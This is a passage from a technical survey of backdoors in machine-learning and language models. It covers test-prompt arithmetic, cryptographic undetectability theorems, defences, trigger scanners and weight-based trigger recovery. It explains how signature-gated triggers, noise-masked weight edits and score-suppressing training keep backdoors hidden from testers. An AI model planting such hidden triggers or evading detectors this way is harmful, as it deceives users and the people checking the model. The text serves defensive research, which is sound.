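Ordinary prompts have no excess sensitivity to give them away, so a checker who distrusts the provider may prefer to send more of them. The number follows from the earlier formula for hitting a backdoor's trigger. If a change to the weights alters the answers to 2% of ordinary prompts, then for a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered answer, the checker needs

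$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98}\approx 148.3$$

or 149 prompts. The same calculation with the average rates that Hoque and colleagues measured on image classifiers gives a sense of the range:

| Change to the classifier | Ordinary images with a new label | Images for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 21.09% | 13 |
| Backdoor | 6.44% | 46 |
| Up to five bit flips | 2.33% | 128 |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.24% | 1,247 |

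The low number for quantization is awkward, because the most common harmless change is also the easiest to detect.

For a language model, 149 prompts are enough only if the intact model always repeats its answers exactly. Even at temperature 0, rounding can occasionally change a word. If that happens on 1% of prompts, a test with 149 prompts will show at least one difference 78% of the time even when the model is intact. The checker then has to distinguish a difference rate of about 3% from one of 1%, which takes about 600 prompts for 95% detection with 5% false positives.

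A change that affects only refusals may alter so few answers to ordinary prompts that no practical number of these prompts would reveal it. Testers can need far fewer prompts if they use sensitive requests. If a tampered model answers 80% of the requests in a set that the original always refuses, there is a 96% chance that it answers at least one of two randomly chosen requests from that set.

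## Tampering that can be proved hard to detect

A tester who sends random prompts will probably never hit a rare trigger, and for some backdoors, cleverer methods provably fail too. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient tester can find by sending it inputs. For a few simple kinds of model, an efficient tester can't find the backdoor even by reading all the weights. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

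In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could deliver an accurate model and then charge applicants for tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

### Two kinds of undetectability

The definition compares an honest trainer, who runs the agreed training method, with an attacker, who runs a different method that also produces a secret key. A tester $A$ receives a model from one of them and outputs 1 to flag it. The tester's advantage is

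$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\right|$$

where $\tilde h$ is a backdoored model and $h$ an honest one. A tester that flags 60% of backdoored models and 10% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.5, and one that flags both equally often has an advantage of 0.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter $n$, such as the length of the key. An advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of $n$. The attacker can therefore make any efficient tester's advantage as small as they like by choosing a long enough key.

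Tampering is black-box undetectable if it is provably hard to detect for a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box undetectability is much stronger because the tester also gets a complete description of the model, including every weight.

### Why a trigger can work like a signature

The simplest backdoor is a password. If the password is 128 random bits, a tester who sends a billion guesses a second for a billion years has about one chance in ten trillion of finding it. But the model has to contain the password in some form to recognize it, so someone who reads the weights could extract it and use it.

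A digital signature avoids this weakness because the model contains only the public key and the attacker keeps the private one. The altered model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it answers as before. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered model differs from the original.

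This holds even if the tester can send inputs to both models and read the altered model's weights. Watching the attacker use the backdoor doesn't help either, because a signature on one message doesn't work for another. But someone who reads the weights may still notice the part that checks signatures, so this backdoor is undetectable only in the black-box sense.

For the white-box result, Goldwasser and colleagues used networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Telling the two apart would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. The attacker can otherwise follow the client's instructions exactly, so a proof that the right program ran on the right data does not rule out tampering. The client also has to make sure the numbers were really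 generated at random.

These networks have only one hidden layer, far fewer than a language model has. The attacker also activates the backdoor by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key and use the backdoor themselves.

### Extensions to larger models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided that honest trainers also obfuscate their finished models. Obfuscation makes a program's code very hard to understand without changing what the program does. If every honest model is obfuscated, a backdoored one doesn't stand out.

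Their version for language models also assumes a method of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, because a prompt has no spare decimal places to hold a signature. All of this is theoretical. The obfuscation it requires is far too slow for practical use, and developers of open-weight models publish their weights unobfuscated.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) attack real image classifiers by adding a faint pattern to some of a finished model's weights and covering it with random noise. They prove that no efficient tester can distinguish the result from the same model with only the noise added, if a well-studied statistical problem is as hard as researchers believe. On one standard image collection, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12.

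Choudhary and colleagues compare the tampered model with a noisy one because, they argue, a fair detector shouldn't reject a model merely for containing harmless noise. But the theorem doesn't rule out detecting the noise itself, so a platform could question any model with unexplained noise. The attack also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 to 8 percentage points, and the larger losses might attract attention.

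Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for some deep networks, even a tester with unlimited computing time can do only slightly better than guessing at whether the network has a backdoor. The proof requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and inputs that are whole numbers. The backdoor lets the trainer turn any input into a very different one that gets almost the same output. Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs, but nobody can feasibly find them. The backdoor gives the dishonest trainer knowledge of where these pairs are, which explains why it can leave so little trace in the weights.

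Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the white-box backdoors from 2022. People without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than the attacker's inputs do.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

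Their approach replaces the real question with random ones. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, but someone has made it give a wrong answer for 37 + 45. The user picks a random number, such as 20, and asks for 37 + 20 and 45 − 20. The program answers 57 and 25. The user then asks for 57 + 25 and gets 82, the correct answer to the original question, without asking that question. If the program is wrong on a random 15% of questions, all three answers are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common final answer makes an error very unlikely.

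The method makes no assumptions about where the attacker put the backdoor, but it requires the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical pattern. The proofs cover answers that are close to linear functions, polynomials and certain yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. There is no obvious way to split a request to a chatbot into random requests whose answers combine into the right one.

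An older defence, which Goldwasser and colleagues analysed in 2022, averages the model's answers to several copies of an input, each with different random noise added, so that a small trigger loses its effect. But the defender has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and an attacker can defeat the averaging by corrupting the answers to all the inputs near a chosen one.

A defender may instead try to recognize the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker picks a function, a trigger is chosen at random, and the attacker then changes the function's output on the trigger and on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of other inputs. The defender gets a function and one input and must decide whether the input is the trigger.

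The defender can label random inputs with the suspect function's answers, learn a new function from them, and see what it predicts for the suspicious input. Few of the random inputs have altered answers, so the new function will probably give the original answer. If the suspect function gives a different answer, the input is likely to be the trigger. With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is small enough relative to the complexity of the functions. With limited time, the defender can still win for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. But if secure obfuscation exists, no efficient strategy works for programs in general.

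Experiments on language models have had mixed results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which simple classifiers used a model's activations to detect that a backdoor was about to take effect, with an AUROC above 0.99. Some of these classifiers were trained on general contrasts that didn't include the trigger.

Switching a backdoor off seems to be harder. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to do this in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by pushing their activations along a direction from such a classifier. This worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a defender wouldn't normally know the trigger. The researchers were worried about abliterated models because their weights already differ from the original's, and someone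 could add a backdoor along with the advertised edit.

### What the theorems mean for jailbreaks

A jailbreak that works for everyone can't be undetectable, even in the black-box sense. The tester can ask a random harmful question and flag the model if it answers. The tester's advantage is the difference between the compliance rates of the tampered and intact models. If these are 87% and 5%, a single question gives an advantage of 0.82. The attacker can reduce it only by making the model refuse more often, which defeats the purpose of the jailbreak.

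This argument assumes that the tester is allowed to ask harmful questions, can recognize a harmful answer and knows roughly how often an intact model would give one. It holds however the attacker changed the weights.

To escape such a test, a jailbreak has to depend on something testers are unlikely to include in their prompts, such as a password, a digital signature or a very narrow subject. But secrecy limits who can use the jailbreak. Someone who publishes an uncensored model for strangers would have to tell them the password, and testers could learn it too. If the trigger were a signature, the uploader would have to sign every request or hand out the private key. A hidden jailbreak is more useful to an attacker who wants to misuse a model that somebody else is running, such as a model that can read a company's files.

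The theorems also assume that the tester doesn't know exactly which weights to expect. Honest training uses random numbers, so it produces different weights each time, and the tester's task is to decide whether a model could have come from honest training. A published model is a single known file, so a tester can detect even a perfectly hidden backdoor added to it by comparing the file's hash with the original's.

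The tester has to compare the files, though, because sending the same prompts to a remote service and to a trusted copy can't reveal a backdoor triggered by a signature. Undetectable backdoors are therefore a danger mainly when the customer can't examine the weights, or when no clean original exists because the attacker trained the model or adapter.

The white-box theorems cover networks with fixed random layers, obfuscated models and image classifiers with added noise, none of which is an ordinary chat model. They prove that no detector can catch every possible backdoor, but they don't show that abliteration or ordinary fine-tuning is hard to detect. Abliteration leaves a conspicuous pattern in the difference between the original and modified weights.

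A theorem favours the defender when a backdoor comes from poisoned training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, concludes that if the training can teach a model to recognize the trigger, the defender can learn to recognize it too. For example, if an attacker installs a backdoor by training a model on 1,000 prompts, each labelled according to whether it contains the trigger, a defender with 1,000 prompts labelled in the same way can run the same training and get a model that recognizes triggers about as well. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a backdoor if the rule for recognizing its triggers is too hard to learn from examples, as a cryptographic rule would be.

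Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as they got more examples. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance.

The labelled examples are hard for a defender to get. Reading the weights doesn't supply them, and a defender who doesn't know a single trigger may not even suspect a backdoor. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly, but such edits may still be detectable. In *Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, detectors without a reference model flagged 91.4% of directly edited checkpoints, with a false-positive rate of 9.7%.

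### Searching for triggers in open-weight models

The triggers of real language-model backdoors are usually much less precise than signatures, so someone searching for a trigger doesn't have to guess the exact phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too. For example, if the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, its first few letters may be enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also make backdoored models give harmful answers.

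*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner for backdoored models. The scanner first gets the model to repeat parts of its training data, because backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples. It then looks for suspicious phrases in this text and inserts them into prompts. A phrase is probably a trigger if the model attends to it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and the model's output becomes unusually predictable. People can use the scanner without knowing what the backdoor does, but they need the model's weights.

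According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models backdoored to write insecure code.

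A jailbreak trigger is more like the insecure-code case, because the harmful answer varies with the request. The trigger may therefore not make the output much more predictable, and Microsoft acknowledges that such backdoors are harder for the scanner to detect.

Triggers are even harder to find when they are topics or situations instead of fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried to extract memorized text from a model with a backdoor that made it talk obsessively about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as "the year is 2028", assuming that the searcher already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement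 learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

In November 2026, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, showed that a checker can sometimes find part of a trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method needs the original model and about five clean fine-tunes of it. For every token $t$ in the vocabulary, it calculates a score $s_t$ for how strongly the weight difference in the early layers acts on that token. It then compares this score with the scores of the same token in the clean fine-tunes:

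$$z_t=\frac{s_t-\bar s_t}{\mathrm{SD}(s_t)}$$

Here $\bar s_t$ and $\mathrm{SD}(s_t)$ are the average and standard deviation of $s_t$ across the clean fine-tunes. A token that scores 8 in the suspect model and also averages 8 in the clean ones has a $z$ of 0, so it isn't suspicious. Another token scores only 3, but its clean average is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its $z$ is 10. The comparison is necessary because the raw scores mostly reflect the original model. Even between two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the token rankings had a correlation of 0.78.

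The token with the highest $z$ was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested in two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. In an earlier competition that Khilar cites, searches that ran the model recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled random sentences. Khilar's backdoors came from training on poisoned examples, not from a cryptographic design, so these results don't contradict the undetectability theorems.

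An attacker who knows the method can still defeat it. Khilar trained eight models to keep the score low, and the method found none of their triggers. The backdoors still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy didn't change. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere. A better way of combining the scores might find the trigger, although attackers could adapt to that too.

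The experiments used models with less than a billion parameters and a backdoor that made them agree with users' mistakes, so it is unclear how well the method would find a jailbreak trigger in a large chat model. Finding the trigger also doesn't show how to repair the model. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.
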